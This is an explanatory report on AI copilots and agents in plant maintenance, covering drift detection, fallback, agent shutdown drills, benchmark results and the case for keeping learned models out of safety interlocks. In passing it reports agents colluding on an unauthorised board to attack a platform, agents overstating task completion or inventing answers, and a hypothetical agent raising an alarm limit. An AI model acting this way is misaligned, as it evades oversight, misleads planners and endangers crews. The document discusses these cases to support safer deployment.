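A copilot that searched the maintenance records could have made matters worse, because it would have found written evidence that the second alarm worked. The records contained several closed work orders for the alarm, but maintenance workers told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that nobody had completed the repairs. One order showed no labour or materials. A supervisor had also stopped the pre-startup instrument checks for lack of time and then initialled them as complete.

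### Changed inputs and changed relations

Model drift is the loss of accuracy as the plant or its data come to differ from what the model was trained on. It can happen even when every sensor works perfectly. The model estimates P(y | x), the probability that a machine is about to fail (y) given its readings (x). *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) separates covariate shift, in which the mix of readings P(x) changes, from concept drift, in which P(y | x) itself changes.

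When a power station moves from steady running to daily starts, the model's input data undergoes covariate shift. The model was trained on readings from a hot pump at constant speed, and now receives readings from a cold pump speeding up every morning. A healthy pump may always have vibrated the same way during starts, in which case the relation between vibration and failure has not changed, but the model can still go wrong because it was trained on few starts. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) notes that models trained in a limited range of conditions may predict badly outside it even when the underlying relation has not changed.

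Daily heating and cooling may also wear the bearings faster. A vibration of 3.3 that once occurred 70 days before the trip might then occur 30 days before it. This change is concept drift, and it may take months to appear, whereas the unfamiliar readings appear on the first morning.

An overhaul can change the relation between a pump's readings and its condition overnight. Suppose new bearings and better alignment reduce pump A's normal vibration from 2.1 to 1.4. A reading of 2.1, which used to be healthy, now indicates wear. If the model still flags readings 1.0 above the old normal, it won't flag a problem until vibration reaches 3.1 instead of 2.4. If vibration rises by 0.06 a day, the planner loses about twelve days of warning. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* also notes that replacing an old component can degrade existing models,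 so even successful maintenance can cause drift.

The remedy depends on the kind of drift. For daily starts, engineers can add examples of healthy starts to the old training data. After the overhaul, the old data no longer describe this pump, so adding to them would train the model on two contradictory definitions of normal.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. An overhaul causes abrupt drift, while a station that goes from starting up once a week to three times a week to every day drifts gradually. Slow fouling of a pump causes incremental drift, and the change between summer and winter cooling water causes drift that recurs every year. Recurring drift is a reason to keep old models, because last winter's model may suit this winter better than one retrained in August.

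### Charts, second sensors and balances

Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor product quality, can detect small, lasting changes that a fixed limit misses. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists two kinds among the methods for detecting drift. An exponentially weighted moving average gives recent readings the most weight. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small errors until their total is too large to be chance.

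When all is well, the daily difference between pump A's measured vibration and the model's prediction might average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average then shifts to 0.1, a chart that signals only when a single day's difference exceeds 0.3 would take 44 days on average to react, because only 2.3% of days exceed that limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart subtracts an allowance of 0.05 from each day's difference and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. After the shift, the total grows by about 0.05 a day and reaches the signal limit of 0.5 in about ten days. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, either chart would give a false signal on a healthy pump at most about once every two years.

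The chart shows that the model's predictions no longer match the pump's readings, but the cause could be a worn bearing, a faulty sensor or a new operating pattern. More elaborate methods have this weakness too. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* describes a method that monitors gradients, which measure how strongly new data would change the model. The paper acknowledges that unfamiliar inputs can also affect the gradients, so a signal may reflect the model's limits rather than a change in the machine.

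A second sensor helps to find the cause. If two sensors on the same bearing disagree, at least one is faulty, and a third can show which. This works only if the sensors don't share a weakness. At Texas City, the level transmitter, the sight glass and the second alarm were separate devices, but together they gave no more protection than one because leaking isolation valves had kept technicians from repairing or cleaning them.

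The plant can check some sensors against physical laws, which don't drift. For example, the water leaving the feed pumps must equal the water entering the boiler plus any that returns to the tank. No such law determines how much a pump vibrates, so the plant has to check vibration readings against related evidence, such as bearing temperature. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, which for pump A means listening to it and feeling the housing.

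Drift in failure predictions is harder to detect because the plant finds out late, or never, whether a prediction was right. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes methods based on the model itself as the most widely studied and applied, and many of them track the model's errors. Vibration predictions can be checked against readings every day, but failures are rare. In the plant with 500 machines and five faults a month, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% means 1.5 more missed faults a month, which could be mistaken for chance for some time. Drift confined to one overhauled pump would barely affect the plant's totals. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* addresses local drift with few confirmed cases by choosing which cases to check. A plant can apply the same idea by sending a technician to inspect a few machines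 rated healthy by the model, starting with those recently rebuilt.

CISA advises operators to keep refining models with new plant data, but frequent retraining can hide slow faults. Suppose software redefines pump A's normal vibration each day as the average of the previous seven days. If vibration rises by 0.06 a day, each day's reading is only 0.24 above that average. A model that flags a difference of 1.0 would not flag the rise before the pump tripped. New data should enter the training set only after somebody has confirmed that the machine was healthy. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* describes a further precaution, a framework with one live model and one idle one. Engineers could run a retrained model as the idle one for a month and compare its flags with the technicians' findings before anyone relied on it.

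### Falling back to fixed alarms and inspection

Fallback is a planned return to fixed alarm settings and scheduled inspection when the model's performance crosses a measured limit. CISA tells operators to set such limits and to write the steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system into their safety and incident procedures. It leaves the values to each plant. The invented station might choose these:

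| Measure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or implausible readings from one machine | 10% in a day | Fixed alarms and hand-held readings for that machine |
| Load or speed outside the training data | One hour in a day | The same, until engineers have retrained and tested the model |
| Alarms that technicians confirm | Below 5% over a month | Fixed alarms and scheduled inspection for that type of machine |
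| Missed faults on feed pumps | One | Fixed alarms and weekly inspection for every feed pump |

Software can apply the first two limits automatically. The others need judgement, because a technician has to decide whether a bearing was really worn. The shift supervisor should be able to order fallback at any hour without asking permission, since a delay may ruin a pump. Turning the model back on is less urgent, so it can wait for the maintenance manager and written test results. The plant also needs the technical means to do both. CISA advises buyers to specify in their contracts when AI features can be disabled, with the operator in control.

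If technicians fall back on hand-held readings that take ten minutes per machine, one round of 500 machines takes 83 hours. A weekly round would occupy two full-time technicians, and a monthly round would take about half of one technician's time. At pump A's rate of wear, vibration takes 48 days to rise from 2.1 to the alarm limit, so a monthly round would catch it in time, but only if the technician compares the reading with last month's. Catching a fault that develops in ten days would require a weekly round.

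A plant that cut those posts when it bought the copilot has a written fallback plan but not the staff to carry it out. The remaining staff must also know where to hold the meter, what each machine normally sounds like and how to plan inspections without a ranked list. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode such manual skills. To keep the crew in practice, the station could run one group of machines without the model for a week every quarter and record which faults the crew found.

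US safety rules do not require a plant to assess this risk before it cuts staff. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, require a safety review of changes in staffing, budgets and organisation. According to the board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, this was the only one of its 26 Texas City recommendations still open in March 2025.

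### Drills that show an agent has stopped

Turning off a predictive model ends its output, but an agent is harder to stop because it may have tasks in progress, access to several systems and other agents working on its behalf. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, proposes a "stand-down drill" in which the organisation tells the agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access any system and is no longer doing anything. The agent's own report that it has stopped proves little if its software tools still work.

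The article argues for drills in which agents work together, and cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the case is poor evidence of how a maintenance agent would behave. But it shows that testing agents one at a time can miss what a group can do.

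At the invented station, a drill could run on a copy of the work-order system. An engineer revokes the agent's access when it is halfway through drafting twenty orders. She then tries its old credentials on the historian, the parts store and the work-order system, all of which should reject them. She watches for new activity for longer than the longest timer in the software, to catch any task scheduled to run later. This search is much easier if the AI system is logged under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine, as CISA advises. If the agent had used the planner's account, revoking its access would lock out the planner, and the log would not distinguish the agent's actions from the planner's.

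The engineer must also find what the agent left unfinished. An open work order may reserve the last spare bearing or list only two of the four valves that a crew has to lock. A planner should review every open order before work resumes.

### Whether off is always safe

The case for switching off a model that may be unreliable is strong when the copilot only gives advice and the plant has kept its old routines. The plant ran for decades without the model, its interlocks do not depend on it, and a model that is switched off cannot recommend the wrong repair.

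But the old routines may have changed because of the model, so the relevant comparison is between the model and whatever will replace it that week. If the station replaced monthly inspections with continuous monitoring, switching the model off leaves pump A at 3.3 with no alarm until 5.0 and no inspection scheduled. Even a model that has drifted until it finds only three faults in five may be better than that.

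Switching the model off also does not undo its earlier actions. If an agent has raised pump A's alarm limit from 5.0 to 9.0, the limit stays at 9.0. The pump trips at 7.5, so the fixed alarm used as a fallback would give no warning before the trip. Stopping the agent halfway through a changeover could leave pump A shut down and pump B not yet ready to run.

Fallback gives people more to do, often when the plant is already behaving unusually. BP assessed that the Texas City operator needed about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift to run his three units when all were steady. On the morning of the explosion, he was also starting one of them up. An operator with that workload could not have taken over monitoring from a model as well.

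A safer sequence starts by removing the agent's power to issue orders or change settings. The predictive model's display stays on, marked as unreliable, while people take over. Engineers restore the approved alarm limits and check them against a record that the agent cannot edit. The planner gives the technicians a list of every machine with an open flag, and they take hand-held readings from those machines before anyone turns the display off. Pump A would be near the top of that list. If the model is giving dangerous advice faster than people can reject it, the supervisor should cut it off at once and send the technicians out immediately afterwards.

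## Errors of language models in maintenance work

The predictive model's flag for pump A gives only the pump's number, the time and the excess vibration. The language model adds the diagnosis, the repair procedure and the details of the draft work order.

Any of these additions can be wrong. If a draft has 40 details and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

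A language model generates text that is likely to follow the text before it, and a made-up reading can fit a sentence as well as a real one. The model can also refer to a pump that doesn't exist. A predictive model can't do that because its output has a fixed form, though it can raise a false alarm or miss a fault. Six language model errors matter most in maintenance.

| Error | In the feed-pump case | Possible result |
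|---|---|---|
| Invented reading | The draft quotes an oil pressure that no sensor measures | A needless repair, or false reassurance |
| Wrong equipment number | The isolations are for pump B's motor | A crew opens pump A with its motor live |
| Miscounted events | The summary mentions two bearing replacements, but the archive holds five | Engineers overlook a recurring cause |
| Plausible repair for the wrong fault | A new bearing, when the shaft is out of line | The new bearing wears out too |
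| Omitted isolation | The list leaves out the valve on the outlet side | Hot water enters the open casing |
| Answer without data | A repair date calculated from weeks when the pump stood idle | A schedule based on nothing |

### Four specialist agents and 141 tasks

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that IBM researchers built around the cooling equipment of a real data centre. It covers four chillers, which produce cold water, and two air handlers, which use that water to cool air. The agents being tested can use 2.3 million sensor readings, about 4,200 work orders from 11 years, and 53 records of how such equipment fails. The researchers spent 18 months writing 141 tasks with reliability engineers.

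Four specialist agents do the work. One fetches sensor readings, one links types of failure to the sensors that can reveal them, one makes forecasts and detects anomalies, and one analyses work orders. A single specialist can handle 99 of the tasks, and the other 42 need several.

The researchers compared two ways of coordinating the specialists. In Agent-As-Tool, a coordinating agent calls one specialist, reads the reply and then decides what to do next. In Plan-Execute, a planner writes out all the steps in advance, a reviewer checks them, and the specialists carry them out. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks with Agent-As-Tool, the most of the seven models, but only 38% with Plan-Execute, where no model completed more than 46%. A plan written before anyone has seen the data is hard to adapt when the data are missing or odd.

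Work orders were the weakest area for the two smaller models the researchers examined more closely. IBM's Granite, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on 18 of 22 tasks about failure types but only 2 of 36 about work orders. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, also succeeded on 18 of the 22, and on 7 of the 36. A plant that chose a small model to run on site would see good diagnoses in a demonstration and could wrongly assume that the model handled work orders equally well.

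Scores also varied with the equipment. Agents completed four of 15 further tasks (26.7%) about compressors in metro trains. On 42 tasks from a maintenance system in production, the result was nearly perfect.

A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, graded the answers by comparing each run with an expert's description of a correct response. The researchers had compared candidate graders with four human experts on 40 tasks and chosen the one whose grades best matched the experts'. But Llama 4 Maverick was one of the seven models tested, so its own scores deserve less trust than the other models' scores.

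### A forecast for a chiller that was off

In Task 507, the agent is asked to predict the energy consumption of Chiller 9 in the week of 27 April 2020. It first has to work out that "energy consumption" corresponds to the chiller's power input sensor, and then fetch the readings for the preceding week. These are all 0.0 from 20 to 25 April because the chiller was off. The correct response is that these data don't permit a forecast.

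Forecasting software would probably return a number anyway. It might predict zero from a week of zero readings, or normal consumption from readings taken when the chiller last ran. The accuracy of either forecast depends on whether somebody switches the chiller back on. The sensor readings can't show whether the operators intend to do that, so the agent should report that the chiller was off and ask them. It should also check the signal that shows whether the chiller is running, since a dead power sensor can read zero too.

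Task 511 sounds almost the same. It asks for the next week's energy use based on data from the week of 27 April, but the correct response is a forecast. Always forecasting would fail task 507 and always declining would fail task 511, so to pass both, an agent has to check whether the readings can support a forecast.

The invented station has the same problem with pump B, which is idle for most of the year. A straight line fitted to months of zero vibration would suggest that its bearing will never wear out.

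Patel and colleagues also examined the logs of about 881 runs to learn why agents failed. The largest group of failures came from the design of the system around the model. In about 10% of cases, an agent failed to ask for clarification. When the researchers let the specialists ask the coordinating agent questions, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. An automated search for new failure types found 160 cases of poor recovery from an error, 122 of overstated completion and 110 of superfluous or ambiguous output. Overstated completion is the most dangerous of these for maintenance, because if an agent reports that it checked pump B's availability when its query failed, the planner may not check it.

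### Newer models and unstable rankings

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so its 65% result is a poor guide to what a model can do in late 2026. The AssetOpsBench results also cover GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, but measure only how closely their plans resemble reference plans. GPT-5 ranked ninth of eleven, but this measure partly reflects wording, so a sound plan loses marks if it is worded differently from the reference.

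Later work has focused on changing the software around the model. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) collects fourteen studies that extend the benchmark. One study tested Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, on 40 tasks with extended reasoning switched on, so that the model worked through each problem in text before answering. Hallucination, the invention of content, fell from 12% to 5%, but accuracy in fetching data and in calling the right specialists did not change. Extended reasoning may therefore reduce invented readings without making the agent less likely to fetch real readings from the wrong pump.

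Another of the studies gave Llama 4 Maverick better access to reference knowledge. With a single search per question, its accuracy on ten tasks was 50% to 68%. When it could search repeatedly and follow links from one fact to another, accuracy rose to about 90%, but an answer took around two minutes instead of 9 to 20 seconds. That delay doesn't matter when a bearing fault can be left for three weeks. The evidence is thin, though, because each of the ten tasks accounts for a tenth of the score.

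A competition based on the benchmark showed that a small test can be a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that 149 teams registered, all using the same Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The organisers scored entries on 11 public tasks and then on 11 hidden ones about types of equipment the teams had not seen. In the part on carrying out plans, the public and hidden rankings of the 13 teams compared showed almost no correlation (−0.13). The public leader fell from 8 correct tasks to 5, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7. Chance could explain much of this because there were so few tasks, but a supplier's score on public tasks is still weak evidence of how its agent will perform on a plant's own equipment.

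The best entries in that part of the contest succeeded by selecting and cleaning responses better, adding fallbacks for failed steps and controlling what the model reads, rather than by designing new agents. Plants can add such measures without waiting for a better model.

Tests in neighbouring fields include more recent models. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), leading models scored below 50% at diagnosing faults in live computer systems as of May 2026. Diagnosing these faults is similar to diagnosing mechanical ones in that the agents read logs, trace dependencies and identify a root cause. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) extends AssetOpsBench to power-grid transformers, with tasks generated from diagnostic standards instead of written by hand.

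### Choosing the right repair

After an alarm goes off, somebody has to decide what to inspect or repair. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests that step with 118 expert-written rules for 16 types of equipment, mainly in buildings. Each rule links sensor conditions, such as a temperature above 80°F for two hours, to a set of things to check. Software broke each rule into the combinations of conditions that could trigger it and turned them into 6,690 multiple-choice questions, most with four options.

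The best of 29 language models scored 73.6% on the test, while nine engineering practitioners averaged 45.0%. Many questions come from the same rules, so the test is about as informative as 130 independent questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. Three leading models scored within one point of each other, which is too close to rank them.

Small changes to the questions exposed weaknesses. The leading model's score fell by 13.8 points when there were ten options instead of four. When the researchers inverted the conditions so that the original answer became wrong, the model still chose that answer 63% of the time. Suppose high vibration at steady load calls for a bearing inspection. A model that has only learned to associate pumps and vibration with bearings will recommend the inspection even when the vibration is normal. It will do well on common faults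 but badly when one reading should rule out the usual explanation.

The wrong options came from rules whose conditions were least like those in the question. A planner's hardest choice is often between causes with similar symptoms, such as a worn bearing and a misaligned shaft, which both make a pump vibrate. The test probably contains few such choices, so the 73.6% score may overstate how well a model would diagnose pump A. A model with that score is still good enough to suggest what a technician should inspect first, because the inspection can correct a wrong diagnosis.

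### Leaving the counting to a database

Fixing some of the errors in the first table does not require a better model. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) attributes many AssetOpsBench failures to the way agents get their data. The agents invented equipment identifiers and sensor readings and miscounted events spread over many documents.

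The two researchers put the benchmark's data into a knowledge graph, a database that stores items such as pumps, sensors and work orders and the links between them. The language model writes a query and the database does the counting, instead of the model reading the records and counting them itself. On 139 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4's score from 65% to 82–83%, or about 24 more correct answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the improvement came from the database rather than the model. The researchers' company develops the graph database they used, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

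For pump A, the model would write a query that counts work orders with this pump's number and the code for a bearing replacement. The database would count them correctly, but if the model put pump B's number in the query, the count would be for the wrong pump. A query is at least short enough for a planner to check, unlike a summary of 200 records.

The score on tasks that needed several specialists stayed at 40%, because 12 of those 20 tasks called for forecasts or anomaly detection, which a database query cannot provide. The study also reports 99% for a version with no language model. The researchers wrote that version's rules around the benchmark's tasks, and 53 of its 139 answers came from knowledge they had put into the code rather than from the graph, so it can't be expected to do as well on new questions.

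A further experiment covers facts missing from the database, such as the ways an electric motor can fail. The model adds these facts to the graph, tagged with their origin, and later queries use them. This method answered 81.8% of 88 such questions. In a plant, if the model invented a failure type, the method would also store it permanently, and later queries would retrieve it like any other record. The tag therefore has to stay visible in every answer and draft that uses the fact.

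### Crashed code and corrected records

An agent can also write a small program for each request. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) reports a test of this approach at IBM with 36 requests about 11 chillers, such as retrieving old work orders, predicting new ones or grouping jobs that a crew could do together. An 8-billion-parameter Granite model completed 72% of the requests, and the much larger Mistral-Large completed 56%. A model reviewed each result, and the researchers then checked that the agent had called the right functions with the right settings. In a separate comparison, removing the step in which Granite reasons in words before writing code cut its completed tasks from 24 to 12.

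Most failures were ordinary programming errors, such as broken syntax, undefined variables and mishandled dates. These are fairly safe because the program stops without producing a work order. In a more worrying failure, Granite filtered the data wrongly and found no alerts. If the chiller has alerts, that result is a false all-clear that looks valid.

The researchers then removed the ready-made analysis functions to test whether Mistral-Large could manage without them. It could still filter and summarise records, but when asked to predict future work orders, it produced no usable result, even with a hint about the method. When given fuller instructions, it invented an answer. This is worse for a planner than an empty result, because the planner may not realise that an invented schedule needs checking.

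Plants could also use agents to repair the faulty maintenance records from which predictive models learn. Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance*, generated logs for an imaginary vehicle fleet and added six kinds of error found in a real company's records:

- the wrong type of vehicle identifier
- vehicles from outside the fleet
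- misspelt or non-standard categories
- missing fields
- entries that only tested the computer system
- wrong completion dates

The researchers had the clean version of every entry, so they could check each correction. The agents handled generic errors well but struggled with errors that required knowledge of the field to correct.

To find a wrong date, an agent must compare two sources. One entry listed a vehicle as in the workshop until 21 June, but its odometer showed that it had driven 108 kilometres that day. In the test, the odometer data and the vehicle register were always correct, and each vehicle had at most one repair. A power station's sensors and equipment lists can also contain errors, so an agent might "correct" a true entry to match a false one. The plant should keep the technician's original entry beside each correction, and engineers should be able to train the predictive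 model without the corrections.

### Equal scores, unequal harm

These tests mostly measure whether an answer is correct, not how much harm a wrong one could do. The AssetOpsBench judge marks whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and returned the right result. De Silva and colleagues also estimate the money that correct recommendations would save, but that estimate does not show whether a wrong recommendation would lead to a wasted trip or an injury.

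Other fields have started to score side effects. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for agents that operate business software in which many actions are irreversible. Automated checks examine the final state of the databases for both success and unintended changes. Claude Fable 5 came first with 51%. An equivalent for maintenance would check whether the agent had reserved the last spare bearing by mistake or closed an order for unfinished work. A separate check is needed to determine whether an action is admissible in the plant's current state, for instance while pump B is dismantled.

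Two drafts for pump A could each get 39 of 40 details right. One lists the wrong gasket. The technician notices when it doesn't fit and loses an hour going back to the store. The other leaves out the outlet valve. Pump B is running and feeds the same pipe, so if the non-return valve leaks, hot water under high pressure can flow back into the casing that the technician is opening. Both drafts get the same score, which is 97.5% if the grader counts correct details and zero if the grader accepts only a perfect draft.

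A plant therefore can't judge from a higher score whether its crews are safer. Suppose an update raises an agent from 90% to 98% correct, so that 1,000 drafts contain 20 errors instead of 100. If all 80 corrected errors were wrong gaskets, the drafts still leave out as many valves as before. The planner may even read the drafts less carefully because errors are rarer.

The plant could count missing isolations separately, but it would take many tests to show that they are rare. If an agent made no such error in 141 representative tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.1% (at 95% confidence), or 21 in 1,000 work orders. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a missing isolation.

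Human planners forget valves too, and if an agent forgot fewer, requiring human drafts would put crews at greater risk. This is a sound argument for unsupervised work orders, but supporting it would require a count of dangerous omissions by planners and agents on the same jobs. The practitioners' 45.0% score on DiagnosticIQ doesn't provide that count, because they were answering multiple-choice questions rather than planning jobs.

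An agent that issues its own orders also removes the planner's and supervisor's reviews. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of missing valves, 4% get past both. Without these reviews, the agent would have to omit 25 times fewer valves to keep the number of omissions reaching the permit issuer the same. In practice, the two reviewers may overlook the same valves, which would make the factor smaller, but the plant would need evidence of this before relying on a smaller factor.

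Letting an agent issue work orders without supervisor sign-off is easier to defend for jobs in which even the worst likely error does little damage. Taking a hand-held vibration reading, for example, doesn't require isolating or opening equipment, and a mistaken order wastes about ten minutes of a technician's time. The plant should set the list of such jobs itself, because an agent allowed to classify jobs might label a bearing replacement as an inspection. Even for jobs on the list, a wrong equipment number can do harm. If an order meant for pump A sends the technician to pump B, she records a healthy reading while pump A's bearing continues to wear.

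## Safety interlocks and why the copilot is kept outside them

A wrong work order can let pump A's bearing wear for weeks, but it does not disable the vibration trip. The interlock stops the pump when vibration reaches 7.5 millimetres per second, whatever the copilot has recommended.

### Sensor, logic and final device

An interlock consists of a sensor that measures a physical condition, logic that checks whether the condition has reached a set limit, and a final device that acts on the equipment. For pump A, these are the vibration sensor on the bearing housing, the protection device with its limit of 7.5, and the circuit breaker that feeds the motor. If any of them fails, the pump may keep running until the bearing breaks up.

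The protection device trips pump A once the reading has stayed above 7.5 for three seconds, so that a single knock on the housing doesn't stop the pump. The device releases a relay, the breaker opens and the motor runs down. Pump B starts automatically. Pump A stays off until an operator resets the trip, because a pump that restarted by itself could injure a technician inspecting it.

Engineers usually wire the relay so that it needs power to keep the pump running. A cut wire or a dead power supply then stops the pump, which is a nuisance but not a danger. A sensor stuck at 2.1 is worse, because the logic keeps receiving a normal reading and does not stop the pump.

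Several other functions in the plant resemble an interlock.

| Function | What sets it off | What it does | On pump A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety interlock | A physical condition reaches a set limit | Brings equipment to a safe state or blocks an action | Cuts the motor's power at 7.5 |
| Alarm | A physical condition reaches a set limit, usually a lower one | Alerts a person, who has to act | Sounds at 5.0 |
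| Control loop | Any difference from a target value | Adjusts the equipment continuously | Changes the pump's speed to hold the boiler's water level |
| Permissive | A command to start | Allows the start only if certain conditions hold | Requires an open inlet valve |
| Software guardrail | A request or answer from an AI system | Accepts, changes or refuses it | Refuses an agent's request to raise the alarm limit |

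These categories can overlap. A permissive serves as a safety interlock if the plant relies on it to prevent an injury. A guardrail is further from being a safety interlock because it checks the agent's requests, not the pump's condition, so it cannot stop a pump whose bearing is failing.

Operators soon notice a broken control loop because it is in constant use. An interlock may not be needed for ten years, and its failure can stay hidden for that long.

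### Demands and the four SIL bands

A demand is an occasion on which the plant needs an interlock. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the interlock does not work on that occasion. When demands are rare and have nothing to do with the condition of the interlock, the accident frequency is

demand rate × PFD.

Suppose pump A develops a serious vibration fault once a year, and the alarm and the operator together deal with 90% of these faults in time. The other 10% reach 7.5, which places one demand on the trip every ten years, or 0.1 a year. If the trip has a PFD of 0.005, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one accident in 2,000 years. A company with 500 such pumps would expect an accident every four years.

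The PFD is roughly the sum of the chances that each part has failed. If the sensor contributes 0.001, the logic 0.0005 and the breaker 0.0035, the PFD is about 0.005. Flawless logic, learned or otherwise, would reduce it only to 0.0045, so the money might be better spent on the breaker.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the band for each level, for functions the plant needs no more than once a year.

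| SIL | PFD | Accidents reduced by a factor of | Time between accidents at one demand in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million years |

For functions in more frequent use, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

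The trip's PFD of 0.005 lies in the SIL 2 band, but that alone doesn't make it a SIL 2 function, because the PFD covers only random hardware failures, such as a breaker that sticks. Systematic failures are built in and recur whenever the same circumstances do. If an engineer enters the limit as 75 instead of 7.5, the trip will fail on every demand, however reliable the breaker is. IEC 61508 addresses such errors by prescribing methods of specification, design and testing, which become stricter at higher SILs. According to IEC (2026), the standard's third edition clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its design has achieved.

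A learned model's mistakes are mostly systematic too. If a model misses a failing bearing once, it will miss it again when given the same readings, unless the model has been changed.

### Two layers with one sensor

The figure of 0.0005 is based on the assumption that the alarm and the interlock fail independently. The alarm misses 10% of faults and the interlock fails on 0.5% of demands, so the chance that both fail on the same fault is 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.0005.

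Suppose the station saves money by connecting one vibration sensor to both the interlock and the alarm. Sensor faults cause a fifth of the interlock's failures, a probability of 0.001, and each of these faults also disables the alarm. The interlock's other failures, with a probability of 0.004, coincide with a missed alarm one time in ten, which adds 0.0004. The chance that both layers fail is therefore about 0.0014, almost three times as high as with separate sensors.

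The simple multiplication is wrong because the PFD of 0.005 is an average over all faults, while the interlock has to handle the faults that the alarm missed. It fails in 0.0014 ÷ 0.10, or 1.4%, of those cases. This is SIL 1 performance, although the trip the station bought has a PFD in the SIL 2 band.

A copilot that depends on the same sensor does little about this. Suppose it finds 70% of faults weeks in advance, provided the sensor works. If the interlock has its own sensor, the copilot cuts the accident frequency from 0.0005 to about 0.00015 a year. If all three share one sensor, the frequency falls only from 0.0014 to about 0.0011, because most of the remaining accidents begin with a dead sensor. At this station, adding a second vibration sensor would reduce accidents more than adding the copilot, since it would cut the frequency from 0.0014 to 0.0005.

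Layers can share other weaknesses, such as a power supply, a software update or a technician who calibrates both with the same faulty meter. At Texas City, the shared weakness was maintenance. A copilot can also become a shared weakness if it drafts the calibration instructions for both the alarm and the trip and puts the same wrong number in each.

Duplicating a device also helps less than it seems to. Two vibration trips with a PFD of 0.005 each would have a combined PFD of 0.000025 if their failures were independent. If 10% of their failures have a common cause, the combined PFD is about 0.0005, twenty times worse. Three predictive models trained on the same archive have the same problem, since all three may lack examples of the same fault. According to IEC, the new edition of IEC 61508's part on hardware introduces requirements on common-cause failures.

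### The argument for exclusion

The usual argument for keeping learned models out of interlocks is that a safety function needs a demonstrated failure rate, and no one can demonstrate a learned model's failure rate in rare conditions.

The argument applies only to learned models, whose behaviour is derived from data by an algorithm, not specified by an engineer. CISA also counts some safety systems and ladder logic, the standard way to program plant controllers, as "non-machine-learning-based AI". Under that definition, a rule against AI in interlocks would ban equipment that plants have relied on for decades.

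Taken literally, the first premise sets a stricter standard for learned models than for ordinary software. It seems to follow from the formula, since calculating an accident frequency requires a PFD, but nobody measures the failure rate of the program that compares a reading with 7.5. Assessors accept that program because its developers followed the prescribed methods and because it is simple enough to check. A tester can quickly cover nearly everything it can do by feeding it readings of 7.4 and 7.6, a two-second spike and a broken-wire signal.

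A fairer first premise would accept either a demonstrated failure rate or a design that engineers can check against a specification. A neural network trained on months of vibration data usually fails the second test, because no specification gives the correct output for each combination of readings. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, describes such functions as driven less by specifications and more by observed data. Anyone defending the model therefore has to rely on its failure rate.

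Showing with 95% confidence that the model's PFD is below 0.01 would take about 300 real demands in a row without a failure. If the true PFD were *p*, the chance of *n* demands without a failure would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance has to be at most 5% when *p* is 0.01, and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At one demand per machine every ten years, 300 demands would take 3,000 machine-years to collect. With one failure, the plant would need about 470 demands in total.

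A company with 500 similar pumps would need six years for this, which is slow but conceivable. It would need 60 years for SIL 3, but only seven months for SIL 1, which requires 29 demands. The burden of proof is prohibitive for the higher levels, but a large operator might meet it for the lowest. The operator wouldn't have to trust the model while collecting the evidence, because it could leave the ordinary trip in control and record, at each demand, whether the model would also have stopped the pump.

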